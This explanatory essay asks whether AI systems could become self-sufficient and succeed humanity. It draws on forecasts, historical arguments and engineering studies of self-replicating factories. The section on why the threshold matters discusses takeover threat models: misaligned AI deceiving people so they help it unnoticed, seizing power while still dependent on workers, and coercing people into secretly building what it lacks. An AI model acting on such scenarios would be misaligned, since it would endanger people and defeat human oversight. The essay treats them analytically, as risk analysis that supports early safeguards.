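# Could AI Systems Develop a Self-Sustaining Civilisation?

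## What would count as a self-sustaining AI civilisation?

A self-sustaining AI civilisation is a hypothetical population of artificial intelligence (AI) systems that, together with the machines and industry that keep them running, could survive, reproduce and grow without any people. Every present AI system depends on people to mine materials, staff power stations and repair computers. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, thinks this dependence could end soon, while the journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks it might never end. Their forecasts in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026) are decades apart.

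### Models, agents and chips

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI model as a computer program that processes inputs to predict, classify or generate something. Most models today learn from data rather than following rules written by hand. A model learns during training, when developers run examples through it and repeatedly adjust its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Inference is the use of the trained model to produce outputs from new inputs. An AI system is one or more models plus the other parts that make them usable, such as a chat window.

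*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI agent, in line with current usage, as a system that makes plans, works through tasks with many steps and uncertain outcomes, and acts on its surroundings, with little or no human oversight. Such an agent might create files, take actions on the web or delegate work to other agents.

A trained model is a collection of numbers, so copying it is as easy as copying any other large file. But training a model and running it (inference) both require chips, usually graphics processing units (GPUs) or Google's tensor processing units. Data centres house large numbers of these chips and supply them with electricity and cooling. An AI "population", meaning the number of copies at work at one time, can therefore grow only as far as chips and power allow. Most of the difficulties discussed below come from this limit.

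### Cotra's test

At the start of 2026, people who follow AI were arguing over whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) had already arrived. OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The commentator Dean Ball had claimed that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 basically qualified. Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, disagreed, but she did not find the disagreement very interesting, because phrases like "cognitive tasks" and "virtually all" mean very different things to different readers. She wanted a milestone that was less open to interpretation.

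Her proposal was self-sufficient AI, meaning a set of AI systems and the physical infrastructure behind them that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Her definition allows growth to stop at hard physical limits. She expects those limits to lie somewhere in space, but for anyone who thinks space settlement is impossible, the limit would be the Earth's carrying capacity. Because the deaths are sudden, people have no time to write down procedures or build missing robots, so the AI systems have to manage with whatever is already in place.

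The infrastructure in this definition is the AI production stack, meaning everything that goes into making and running AI. Cotra sketches a version based on today's hardware. Mines supply high-purity quartz, and factories turn it into silicon wafers. Lithography machines etch circuits into the wafers to make chips. The chips go into very large buildings, which need power plants and a grid. Robots would have to build and maintain all of it. The stack also includes software and transport.

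It is hard to say where the list ends. Clara Collier, who interviewed Cotra and Lee, pointed out that the chips and energy behind AI are difficult to separate from the rest of the economy, because somebody also has to mine the ores, run the logistics and make many thousands of components. Cotra guessed that general-purpose robots would probably take on the full range of tasks, much as language models came to cover coding, conversation and essay writing at around the same time, but she did not say where the boundary lies.

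But the test does suggest a working rule. An input belongs to the stack if losing it would eventually stop the production of new copies and nothing else could replace it. The road to a quartz mine belongs by this rule, while farms, hospitals and schools belong only as long as people work at the mine. In this respect, an AI civilisation could get by with a smaller economy than ours, though probably not a much simpler one.

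### Running, replacing, growing

Three different achievements sit inside Cotra's definition, and a population of AI systems could manage one without the next.

The least demanding standard is keeping existing machines running. Cotra compares this to how a living body fights decay. Power lines fail and buildings leak, so AI systems would have to direct robots to find and fix the faults just to avoid shutting down. A population that could do only this would depend on its existing stock of spare parts.

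The parts themselves eventually wear out, and the population must then make replacements, which is much harder than installing them. A robot with a screwdriver can swap a failed chip for a spare, but making the spare requires a mine, a wafer factory, a lithography machine, and the factories that make parts for the lithography machine. A population that had all this could maintain its size for as long as its ores and energy lasted.

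The definition requires the growth level, since the number of copies has to keep increasing. At first, the AI systems might manage this through software alone, by distilling themselves into smaller models or making their code more efficient so that more copies fit on the same hardware. Cotra expects those gains to run out, after which the population would need more mines, factories and power. As it grew many times larger, it would exhaust its familiar materials and energy sources and have to find others. It might also have to cope with heat and pollution from its own industry, or prepare for a geomagnetic storm, a disturbance of the Earth's magnetic field that can damage power grids. She concludes that it would need to discover new science and eventually go far beyond what people know.

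The definition sets a high bar. A data centre with a solar farm and a repair robot would reach only the lowest level of self-sufficiency.

### What AI could do and what is in place

Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, had earlier proposed something similar as a definition of AGI in a post on X, reported by Coinlive. An AI would qualify if it could continue civilisation on its own after all humans had disappeared, provided it had been loaded into robot bodies. He admitted that this would be very hard to measure. He wanted to capture the point at which AI stops being a tool that constantly needs people and becomes more like a living thing that can look after itself.

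The robot bodies make the difference. Buterin's thought experiment supplies them free of charge, so it tests only what the AI is capable of. Cotra's test supplies nothing. Suppose that AI systems had become able to run and repair a power station through robots, but that the electricity companies still employed people for the job and had never bought the robots. Buterin's AI passes. Under Cotra's definition the same AI may well fail, because the grid could go down before it had built the bodies it needed to save the grid. (She allows that it might find some creative way out.)

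Cotra regards this reliance on deployment as an advantage of her definition. She expects AI companies, chip factories and the makers of chip-making equipment to race to automate themselves as soon as the technology allows, and she doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years. If she is right, the two definitions would be met at nearly the same time. If factories and grids change over slowly, they could be met decades apart, and forecasters would have to state which one they mean.

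### From a population to a civilisation

Cotra uses "population" and "civilisation" almost interchangeably, but "civilisation" normally implies more. A civilisation's ways of dividing labour, allocating scarce goods and settling conflicts outlast any individual member. It also maintains its own knowledge, which each generation can correct and extend, and it survives shocks that its founders did not foresee.

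The word "indefinitely" already implies two of these, the renewal of knowledge and a good deal of resilience, because a population that ran on inherited human designs and could not improve them would fail when the easy ores ran out. Social organisation is a further requirement, since one could imagine a single, tightly integrated control program that runs every mine and factory on Earth and passes Cotra's test without containing anything that resembles a society. Millions of separate agents with different tasks, competing for the same chips, would in practice need some kind of order among them.

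The definition does not require consciousness, superintelligence or hostility, though readers tend to assume it does. Whether a system is conscious has no bearing on whether it can make chips. Buterin explicitly treats superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best human minds, as a separate stage at which people no longer add anything useful to the work. He thinks board games such as chess reached that stage only in the past decade. Cotra expects a self-sufficient AI population to train much more capable successors quickly, but she leaves this out of the definition because she wants a minimal threshold. Her illustration also requires no hostility from the AI systems, which carry on after a plague kills everyone.

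A self-sustaining AI civilisation need not include humanoid robots. Cotra and Lee discussed the possibility that very capable AI would skip the robot economy and develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Cotra takes this path more seriously than Lee, who thinks it might require a different kind of technology that would take decades to develop.

### Populations that still need some people

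A yes-or-no test is awkward for something that will probably arrive gradually. Cotra expects an ambiguous period in which AI systems do most of the research, robots are everywhere, and people still handle odd tasks. Nobody would know exactly how replaceable those people were or be able to test it.

In the interview, Cotra therefore suggested weaker milestones, based on how many people an AI population of a given size needs and whether they must be experts or could be anyone an AI can instruct. In her example of the second case, an AI directs a group of unskilled workers step by step, using cameras on their heads and earpieces. Lee agreed that a society like this could become possible a decade or more before robots can do everything, but he thought it would take far more than the thousand workers she had proposed, and he hoped people would refuse. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people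 are currently necessary.

She wants researchers to map the whole stack and track that number as it falls, and she thinks one or more of these weaker milestones will matter more to policy than full self-sufficiency. Her reason is that as long as AI needs millions of willing workers, they can in principle refuse to work, but once it needs only thousands or hundreds, a small group of defectors or coerced people could be enough to keep it running.

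*Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) also treats self-sufficiency as a matter of degree. It considers machine industry on Mars, where machines would have the advantage of not needing an Earth-like habitat, and describes dependence on human-controlled resources as "neither binary nor permanent". An outpost could start with supplies from Earth and import less as it became able to make more of its own parts.

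### Why the threshold matters

Most of the interest in self-sufficient AI comes from the fear that misaligned AI, meaning AI whose behaviour conflicts with what people intend, could kill everyone. RAND, an American research organisation, examined that fear in a May 2025 report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer (2025) explains that his team started from the hypothesis that no one can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it using scenarios involving nuclear war, engineered pathogens and deliberate heating of the climate. They found no plausible route to extinction through nuclear weapons, but could not rule out extinction through pathogens or climate heating.

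The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) lists the RAND report's four conditions. The AI would need the objective of causing extinction and integration with key cyber-physical systems (machinery under computer control). It would also have to survive and operate without human maintainers, and persuade or deceive people so that they helped it and did not notice what it was doing. Vermeer argued in Scientific American that the AI would need to operate without maintainers because society would start to collapse well before the last people were dead. Some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to keep hunting for them after the workers who ran its power stations had gone. In the pathogen scenario, the RAND team thought that the infrastructure AI currently relies on "would almost certainly shut down".

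That reasoning works well for a pandemic but less well for the climate scenario. The team's list of minimum capabilities for that scenario has only three items (mass production of the chemicals, concealment, and the objective), and the gases would stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years whatever happened to the AI that released them. An AI that did not care about its own survival might not need to outlast us. The condition applies most strongly to an AI that has to survive to pursue its aims. Cotra frames it this way, arguing that AI systems that killed everyone before they could sustain themselves would also be destroying themselves.

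Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, have turned this intuition into a mathematical model. It involves no scheming. Families of AI systems reproduce at different rates, and the question is which behaviour spreads. "Aligned" systems spend a share *c* of their potential growth on helping people; "self-directed" systems spend everything on copying themselves. Now and then, with probability *p* in each generation, a shared failure hits a whole family, and people help to restore it. If people repair only the systems that have helped them, and offer no other reward, the share of aligned behaviour that natural selection favours is

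$$f^* = \frac{p}{c} - (1-p)\,\frac{h_A}{h_H},$$

with a floor of 0 and a ceiling of 1. Here $h_H$ is the capacity of people to restore AI after a failure and $h_A$ is the capacity of AI to restore itself. Helping people is a kind of insurance, and it loses value as the AI gets better at its own repairs. With *p* = 0.1 and *c* = 0.2, selection favours an even mixture when AI cannot repair itself at all, and no help for people once its own capacity exceeds about 56% of theirs.

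The fate of the human population then depends heavily on $h_A$. Lo and Zhao prove that if it is zero, and if the human capacity for repair vanishes as people do, human numbers cannot converge to zero. In one of their simulations, people decline because only 20% of AI behaviour is aligned and they need 32%. But with fewer people to make repairs, each failure does more damage to the AI population, which collapses, and people recover until the cycle begins again. When AI can sustain its own growth, the loss of people no longer causes this collapse. In 52% of 1,000 runs of such a case, alignment reached the level that people needed within ten human generations.

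A small capacity for self-repair is not enough for an AI population to grow without people. In another pair of examples from Lo and Zhao, with a failure in one generation out of twenty, a self-directed AI population without human help shrinks over the long run if its self-repair parameter, $h_A$, is 0.0003 and grows if it is 0.5. The threshold that matters is the one at which the population can grow alone, which is close to Cotra's. None of these numbers comes from measurements of real AI, and the model leaves out both coordinated action by AI systems and the companies that decide which of them to build. Even when the human population in the model never converges to zero, it may still fall very far.

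Critics of the RAND report made a related complaint in a published reply. They wrote that the report tests how hard it is to kill everybody, but that those who seize power seldom do it that way. They pointed to the Netherlands in 1940, a country of nine million that surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people. An AI that had first gained control could cause extinction later, by any means and over any length of time, and could meanwhile pay or persuade people to do its physical work. The critics also saw no reason why an advanced AI would keep to the three methods that RAND chose to study. Their first objection rightly separates the loss of control from the death of the last person, which the RAND conditions treat as one event. Only the death of the last person requires machines that can keep running without people. The second objection is difficult to assess because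 it relies on methods nobody has described.

Cotra thinks it plausible that AI systems could take over the world, and hold it securely, before reaching her milestone of self-sufficiency, while they still depended on people for key physical tasks. They might even become self-sufficient by manipulating or coercing people into building what they lacked, perhaps in secret, as a misaligned system does in the fictional scenario *AI 2027*. She therefore argues against waiting for obvious self-sufficiency before putting safeguards in place. She also finds the milestone useful now, because an AI that tried to seize power this year would first have to make itself less dependent on people, and people could watch for the attempt.

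## Who has argued that machines will succeed humanity, and why?

Writers were predicting that machines would replace humanity long before AI existed. This is usually called succession, meaning that machines take over from people as the beings that carry on civilisation. People who discuss succession may be making different claims. One is that machines *could* carry on civilisation without people, which is a claim about engineering, and Cotra's test is one way of making it precise. Another is that they *will*, which is a forecast that also depends on whether people build the machines and whether anyone stops them. A third is that they *should*, which is a moral judgement that someone can reject while believing that succession is certain. The best-known arguments are mostly about whether machines will succeed humanity, and they tend to assume that machines could.

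An essay on OUPblog, the blog of Oxford University Press, is an exception. It opens with a 2023 remark by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who found it "quite conceivable" that humanity is a passing phase in the evolution of intelligence. It then lists requirements much like Cotra's, including robots to repair the hardware, recycle its materials and mine new ones. Living things already do all this with molecular machinery so small that DNA stores a bit of information in fewer than 50 atoms. The essay leaves open whether machines could ever match that.

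### Butler's clover

On 13 June 1863 The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, published *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by the English writer Samuel Butler, signed "Cellarius". Butler wrote that people were "creating our own successors" by giving machines ever more power to regulate themselves. He thought people would become the inferior race but would live on, as horses and dogs live with us, probably in more comfort than before. Butler lived in New Zealand for four years and got hold of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* shortly after he arrived, according to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of nineteenth-century ideas about machines and evolution.

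Butler also considered what would happen to the machines if people disappeared. "Were mankind to cease, the machines would be as badly off or even worse", he wrote, because people fed them, repaired them and built their young. His question is close to Cotra's test, which the machines of 1863 failed. His letter to The Press therefore describes a kind of succession without self-sufficiency, in which machines come to rule the world while people still do all the work of reproducing them.

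Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) develops the argument. Its narrator visits a country that has destroyed nearly all its machinery and translates the treatise that led to the destruction. The treatise's fictional author fears "the extraordinary rapidity with which [machines] are becoming something very different", not any existing machine. He argues from the trend, as many people now do about AI.

He then answers the objection that machines have no reproductive system because people have to make them. Red clover cannot reproduce unless bumble bees carry its pollen, yet nobody concludes that it has no reproductive system. The bee is part of that system, and he argues that people can be part of the machines' in the same way. Another objection is that no steam engine ever built a steam engine. He answers that a complicated machine is more like a city, in which each part has its own special breeders.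 This second answer is still sound, because no single machine has to copy itself if an industry as a whole can make every machine in it. John von Neumann's theory of self-reproduction later gave this possibility a mathematical basis.

The clover is a good test of the first answer, because farmers in Butler's New Zealand were growing it without bumble bees. Colonists had brought honey bees in 1839, but red clover did not set seed until bumble bees arrived in 1885, according to An Encyclopaedia of New Zealand's *Bees, Bumble* (1966). *Nature Notes*, a New Zealand newspaper column, reports instead that a large paddock yielded up to a few pounds of seed before 1885, probably because moths and honey bees pollinated some of the flowers. The Canterbury Acclimatisation Society had tried to import bumble bees in 1876, but they were all dead on arrival. Once live bumble bees were established, New Zealand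 soon had seed to export.

Butler was therefore right that a thing can reproduce and thrive with outside help. But his clover is not self-sufficient. The plants in those paddocks were alive but could barely replace themselves, and a data centre would be in roughly the same position if the chip factories had lost their workers.

The analogy has other weaknesses. Bees visit clover for food, and people similarly look after machines because machines are useful to them, but the help lasts only as long as the benefit does. Machines that stopped serving people would need another way to get people to work for them, and people, unlike bees, can notice where an arrangement is heading and withdraw from it. Machines also need far more help than clover does. Clover grows its own roots, leaves and seeds and needs bees only to deliver pollen, whereas Cotra guesses that AI currently needs tens of millions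 of people.

Butler himself did not claim much for the comparison. In a preface to *Erewhon*, he described the machine chapters as an example of the "specious misuse of analogy", aimed at another book that he declined to name. He was also unclear about what people ought to do. At the end of the 1863 letter, he called for every machine to be destroyed, then added that if this was impossible, our servitude had already begun.

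His best argument that machines could succeed humanity is a passing remark in the letter. He wrote that machines may eventually develop reproductive organs because "man's interest lies in that direction". That is, people will build the missing parts because they profit from each one. Cotra expects AI companies and chip factories to race to automate themselves for the same reason.

### Moravec's dates

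Butler gave no dates. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave several, and they rest on a calculation that anyone can check. He began with the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, because its function is relatively well understood. As Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, explains, it detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second, and a robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. This gives

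$$10^6 \times 10 \times 100 = 10^9 \quad\text{and}\quad 10^9 \times 10^5 = 10^{14}$$

instructions per second for the retina and the whole brain respectively. He then extended the historical fall in the price of computing until that much power became cheap.

In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) describes how his forecasts changed. In *Mind Children* (1988), he estimated the brain's computing power at 10 trillion operations per second by scaling up from the retina according to the number of neurons. He expected a $10,000 computer to reach that by about 2020 or 2030. In *Robot* (1999), he scaled by volume instead, which raised the estimate to 100 trillion. Computing prices had fallen faster than he expected, so he now predicted that a $1,000 personal computer would reach the higher figure by about 2030, which is a hundred times as much computing per dollar as in his first forecast.

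Moravec's hardware forecast has held up well. Grace (2015) compared his price curve with her own data and found them "pretty consistent", although her estimate of the price was three times what the curve implied. Her conversion makes his 100 trillion instructions equivalent to about 43 trillion floating-point operations, the usual measure for graphics chips. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5080, a graphics card that went on sale at $999 in January 2025, performs about 56 trillion per second. The rest of the computer costs extra, but in 2026 Moravec looks right and perhaps slightly early. This does not establish that such a card has the power of a human brain, and Moravec himself called the step from retina to brain "a risky extrapolation".

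His forecast for robots has been much less accurate. Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, describes four generations of "universal robots", meaning robots about the size of a person that can do almost any simple chore. The first, with the computing power of a lizard's brain, would arrive perhaps by 2010. The second would learn from experience like a mouse, the third would rehearse tasks in its head like a monkey, and only the fourth would reason abstractly like a person. No such robot was on sale in 2010, and the order was wrong too. Language models were writing essays and computer programs before anyone could buy a robot that would reliably do almost any household chore.

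The order matters for self-sufficiency, since Moravec's path would have produced a workforce first and engineers later. He knew how hard it was to build the workforce. He reported that customers for industrial robots in the 1990s routinely rejected machines that got lost or fell down stairs after a month of flawless operation, because they wanted six months without a failure. A chip factory with no people in it would presumably need robots that could run even longer without failing.

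Moravec nevertheless called intelligent machines "a near-term inevitability", barring cataclysms, because each step towards them would benefit the people who made and used them. He also thought the machines could displace us from existence rather quickly. His evidence supports the first prediction better than the second. We can use growth in computing power to estimate when a machine might be able to plan a mine, but not to work out who would dig it. Moravec also assumes that general industrial progress will supply the factories that would make the robots' parts.

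### Arguments from competition

A different kind of argument, which does not depend on any particular technology, holds that intelligence is such an advantage that whatever has the most of it will end up in charge. Steven Dick, a historian of astronomy, applied this to the whole universe in *Bringing Culture to Cosmos* (2003). His "Intelligence Principle" holds that the drive to maintain and improve knowledge and intelligence is the main force in cultural evolution. A society that can raise its intelligence will do so, or fail to do so "at its own peril". Culture changes far faster than biology, and the oldest civilisations, if there are any, could be billions of years older than ours.

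Dick concludes that a technological civilisation stays biological for about its first century in the computer age, then is a mixture of people and machines for the rest of its first thousand years. If it survives longer, it will almost certainly have become "postbiological", meaning that artificial intelligence has replaced biological intelligence. Since he assumes that a civilisation is biological for about a thousand years out of a possible billion, he estimates that only one civilisation in a million is biological.

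That last figure comes almost entirely from the assumed billion years. If civilisations lasted only 10,000 years in total, one in ten would be biological, and the astronomer Michael Garrett has suggested that AI civilisations may be short-lived. The Intelligence Principle is also more an assumption than a finding. Dick admits that there is no widely accepted theory of cultural evolution and that he is extrapolating from current trends on one planet. He grants that moral objections might slow the change but expects them to lose their force "as the Intelligence Principle asserts itself", which assumes the point in dispute. He also assumes that machines will be able to repair themselves and build better versions of themselves.

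Scientific American's *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future* illustrates the competition with two countries run by AI, in which people no longer contribute anything to the economy. One spends heavily on keeping its people happy, while the other puts more into resources and technology. The second grows more powerful, may take over the first, and might eventually dispense with its own people. This is a good argument that machines will succeed humanity once the economy no longer needs human work, but it doesn't show that such an economy is possible. The article predicts that companies combining human owners with machine operations will appear long before any pure robot civilisation. It also notes that bacteria did not disappear when animals evolved, so people might keep some niche of their own.

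Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, has made the most explicit recent case that machines will succeed humanity. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that succession "to digital intelligence or augmented humans is inevitable", and gave four reasons: no government or organisation can impose a single view of how the world should be run; researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works; they will not stop at the human level; and over time the most intelligent things will gain resources and power. Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) reports a very similar list.

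Patel accepted all four, but the argument is weaker than it looks. Governments can stop a technology without agreeing on how the world should be run, as they did when they phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. The link between intelligence and power is also loose. Humans are more intelligent than chimpanzees and have more power, but presidents have more power than physicists without generally being more intelligent. Acquiring most of the world's resources would not make AI systems able to produce them, since an AI that owned every mine might still need human miners. Sutton's conclusion also allows the future to belong to "augmented humans", who are still people in some sense, so it could come true without a machine civilisation.

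Sutton expects superintelligent agents to take several decades, and expects it to take longer still before they design and replicate things without prompting, according to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge*. He told Patel that future AI systems may design new systems instead of copying themselves. This would make little difference to the need for mines and chip factories, because a new design needs hardware just as much as a copy does.

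### Would it be a good thing?

Moravec and Sutton both welcome succession. Moravec regards the machines as our "mind children" and humanity's best chance of a long-term future, and he thinks we should "bow out when we can no longer contribute". He hoped "tame" superintelligences would look after people in their retirement, for a while. In *The future of AI*, a talk at the University of California, Los Angeles, Sutton (2026) presented AI as the inevitable next big step in the universe's development. He wrote in the abstract that we should therefore embrace it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

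Being inevitable would not make succession good, because plenty of inevitable things are bad. Sutton gave better reasons in a conversation with Patel. He said that understanding intelligence would be a great success for science, that humanity's record so far is not very good, and that we can choose whether to see AI systems as offspring or as strangers. Patel replied that kinship is not much of a reason to hand over the future, since the Nazis were human too and we would not want to hand it to them. He wanted to know what kind of change was coming before he agreed to it, and suggested that people should at least try to give AI good values, as parents do with children. Sutton doubted that there are universal values to give.

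The philosopher Nick Bostrom raised a different worry in *Superintelligence*. He imagined a society far more advanced than ours, full of intricate and intelligent structures, in which nothing is conscious and nobody's welfare counts. He called it "a Disneyland with no children". The kind of competition Dick and Sutton describe would not prevent this outcome, because it rewards intelligence and productivity, and consciousness may contribute to neither.

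Bostrom's worry would not apply to machines that could enjoy their lives or suffer. Their welfare could matter for its own sake, whatever they were made of, and a civilisation of such machines might contain much that was good. People who hold this view can hope for machine descendants and still object to particular ways of getting them. Sutton suggested to Patel that people should seek change that is voluntary rather than imposed. That condition would rule out any succession in which the machines killed us.

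## Can machines make every machine they depend on?

Butler's imagined author thought that a whole industry of machines might make machines that no single machine could. In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann worked out the logic by which a machine could, in principle, build a copy of itself. Engineers have since tried to solve the much harder problem of what ore, power and parts such a machine would need.

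### Von Neumann's constructor

Von Neumann started from two beliefs that seem obvious but contradict each other. The first is that living things reproduce and have become more complex as they evolved. The second is that a machine tool seems to be more complex than anything it makes, because it needs a full description of the product as well as the means to build it. If that were always true, each generation of machines would be simpler than the last.

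In lectures published in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, he imagined a machine floating among an unlimited supply of simple parts, such as rigid girders, "muscles" that contract, and devices that weld pieces together or cut them apart. It has a constructor (A), a copier (B) and a controller (C), and it carries a coded description of some machine X, written φ(X). It works as follows:

1. C switches on B, which turns the description into two identical copies.
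2. C switches on A, which follows one copy as a set of instructions and builds X from the surrounding parts, using up that copy as it goes.
3. C attaches the other copy to X and releases the pair.

So far the machine has only made something else. But X can be any machine, so let it be A + B + C. The machine then builds another A + B + C and hands it a description of A + B + C, so the offspring can do the same. With two copies the parent ends up without a description of its own and cannot reproduce again. Von Neumann's editor pointed out that making three copies solves this, which gives

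$$(A+B+C)+\varphi(A+B+C)\;\longrightarrow\;2\times\big[(A+B+C)+\varphi(A+B+C)\big].$$

The machine follows its description to build A, B and C, and separately copies the description without interpreting it. This answers an old and common objection, reported in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), that a machine must contain a description of itself in order to copy itself, that this description must contain a description of the description, and so on for ever. Von Neumann's description covers only A, B and C. It doesn't have to describe itself, because B copies it as a photocopier copies a page, whatever language the page is in.

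If the description also includes another machine, D, the system will make a D along with each copy of itself. If a random error changes D's part of the description, later generations inherit the change. An error in the part that covers A, B or C will usually leave the next generation unable to reproduce. Von Neumann concluded that machines below some minimum complexity can only make simpler ones, while those above it can make machines at least as complex as themselves. He guessed that the minimum was in the millions of parts.

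Von Neumann later developed a more rigorous version on a grid of squares, each in one of 29 states, and proved that a pattern on it can reproduce itself, so there is no logical barrier to self-reproduction.

The proof leaves out most of the problems an AI civilisation would face. Von Neumann admitted that by assuming ready-made parts he had "thrown half of the problem out the window", and perhaps the more important half. He also assumed an unlimited supply of those parts, and set fuel and energy aside in his first design. The proof does not cover wear either, although he discussed errors elsewhere in the lectures. Engineers designed the computers of his day to stop at the first error so that somebody could find the fault. A factory with no engineers would have to behave more like a living thing, which works around the fault or blocks off the damaged region and carries on.

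### What closure means

How impressive a self-copying machine is depends on what somebody hands it. Freitas and Gilbreath give the extreme case of a robot that "reproduces" by putting a fuse into a second robot that is complete except for the fuse. Engineers therefore ask about closure, the share of its own parts, materials, energy and information that a productive system supplies for itself. Full closure has several components:

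- **Parts:** if someone took the factory and all its machines to pieces, could the factory have made every piece?
- **Matter:** can it carry out every operation on materials that its own construction requires?
- **Energy:** can it generate enough energy, in a form its machines can use?
- **Information:** can it direct and control all the work?

A fully closed factory still takes in sunlight and ore, but it collects them without outside help. It must also replace parts as fast as they wear out. A factory that could make every type of bearing it uses, but only half as fast as they wear out, would eventually run out of working bearings.

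Adding a machine to make one missing part tends to create a need for others, because the machine has parts of its own. Suppose we list the 1,000 kinds of part in a factory, and the machines needed to make each kind add, on average, *m* new kinds to the list. Each new kind also adds *m* more on average, so the complete list has 1,000/(1 − *m*) kinds if *m* is less than 1. That is 2,000 kinds if *m* is 0.5 and 10,000 if *m* is 0.9. If *m* is 1 or more, the list never ends.

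The list does end for the world economy, which makes all its own machines. Von Tiesenhausen and Darbro (1980), in *Self-replicating systems*, argued that it must end for any set of machines. Existing machines contain a finite number of kinds of part, a finite number of operations can make those parts, and a smaller number of machines can perform those operations. This is correct, but a finite number can still be enormous. Freitas and Gilbreath concede that nobody knows the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy.

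### NASA's lunar factory

In the summer of 1980, a NASA study at the University of Santa Clara tried to design a factory with full closure. The factory would land on the Moon as a 100-tonne "seed", spend a year unpacking, and then make 100 tonnes of its own components every year, enough to build one copy of itself.

In Freitas and Gilbreath's design, five paving robots would use focused sunlight to melt lunar soil into basalt slabs, which would form the floor of a disc-shaped factory 120 metres across. Mining robots would dig soil from a ring around the edge. A chemical plant would use acid to extract the useful elements, a fabrication section would cast parts and finish them with lasers, and robots would assemble the parts into new machines. A canopy of solar cells would cover the whole site and supply about 1.7 megawatts.

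The team assumed the seed mass and the replication time rather than deriving them. They chose 100 tonnes partly because four Apollo missions could have carried roughly that much to the Moon, and partly because it lay between earlier estimates. Their estimates for the separate subsystems then added up to between 63 and 146 tonnes. That range includes 100, but it is so wide that the check was not very demanding. The team called the design a proof of principle and its numbers "only crude estimates".

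Their calculation about raw materials is more informative. For each element *n*, they asked how many kilograms of lunar soil the factory must process to make one kilogram of new machinery:

$$R_n = \frac{O_n}{E_n I_n}.$$

Here $O_n$ is the element's share of the machinery by mass, $I_n$ is its share of the soil, and $E_n$ is the fraction that the chemical plant extracts, which the team set at 0.93. A plant that extracts every element from the same soil must process enough soil to supply the scarcest one. Lunar soil is 6.8% aluminium, so machinery that was 10% aluminium would need only 1.6 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machinery to supply that metal. But the soil contains just 14 parts per million of copper, so if the machinery were 1% copper, the factory would have to process about 750 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machinery.

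Machinery with the same mix of 84 elements as American industry in the 1970s would require digging up 2,984 kilograms of raw material per kilogram of machinery. The lunar factory, which the team had designed around 18 elements, would require 45 kilograms. In every case the team studied, between 2 and 14 kilograms were enough for more than 90% closure. Freitas and Gilbreath estimate that going from there to 100% closure requires 10 to 1,000 times as much digging.

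These figures count only elements, and a factory can have all the silicon it needs and still be unable to make a chip. For closure more broadly, the study quoted a range of 90–96%, but this came from earlier work on space factories that made other products rather than copies of themselves. The parts such a factory could not make for itself, the remaining 4–10%, became known as "vitamin parts" because they are light but essential. The usual examples were microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments.

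### The last few per cent

If a factory makes a share *c* of its output from local resources, each tonne of imports supports 1/(1 − *c*) tonnes of product. When *c* is 96%, that is 25 tonnes. Suppose a 100-tonne factory and all its copies each make one copy a year. The number of factories then doubles every year, increasing by one in the first year and by 512 in the tenth.

| Closure by mass | Product per tonne imported | Imports for the first doubling | Imports for the tenth doubling |
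|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 3.3 tonnes | 30 tonnes | 15,360 tonnes |
| 90% | 10 tonnes | 10 tonnes | 5,120 tonnes |
| 96% | 25 tonnes | 4 tonnes | 2,048 tonnes |
| 99% | 100 tonnes | 1 tonne | 512 tonnes |

High closure keeps imports small at first, but unless it reaches 100%, imports have to grow as fast as the industry does. If they stop, as they would for an AI population whose suppliers had all died, the factory can only use up its stores. With 96% closure and 40 tonnes of vitamin parts in store, it could build ten copies of itself. It could not build a working eleventh copy without more of those parts, and the original and its ten copies would eventually fail as their chips and bearings wore out.

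The missing few per cent are also usually the hardest to make, partly because designers who can import a little choose parts that are light and difficult to make. Even a small part can require large equipment to make it. *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (Borgue and Hein, 2020) describes a design for a spacecraft of under 100 kilograms that could copy 70% of its own mass, mostly by 3D printing, with microchips brought from Earth. Printers that could make solar cells and electronics existed, but each weighed more than the whole spacecraft. Borgue and Hein think their partial replicator would become worthwhile on missions that need more than about a dozen probes.

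*Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello et al., 2016) treats growing imports as the main problem. Like the NASA study, it finds that nearly full closure is vastly easier than full closure, because chip-making needs heavy equipment that would absorb much of a young industry's resources. But in its model of a growing lunar industry, launching even just the tiny chips becomes too expensive within a few decades, and the Moon would then need its own lithography machines.

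Metzger and colleagues propose closing the gap gradually. The first machines from Earth would build a cruder second generation from poor alloys and imported electronics. Later generations would make circuit boards, then lithography machines, then chips, and finally everything. They calculate that 12 tonnes landed over about 20 years could grow into 156 tonnes of equipment with 60 humanoid robots. With 41 tonnes landed and faster manufacturing, the equipment could reach 40,000 tonnes, with as many as 100,000 robots.

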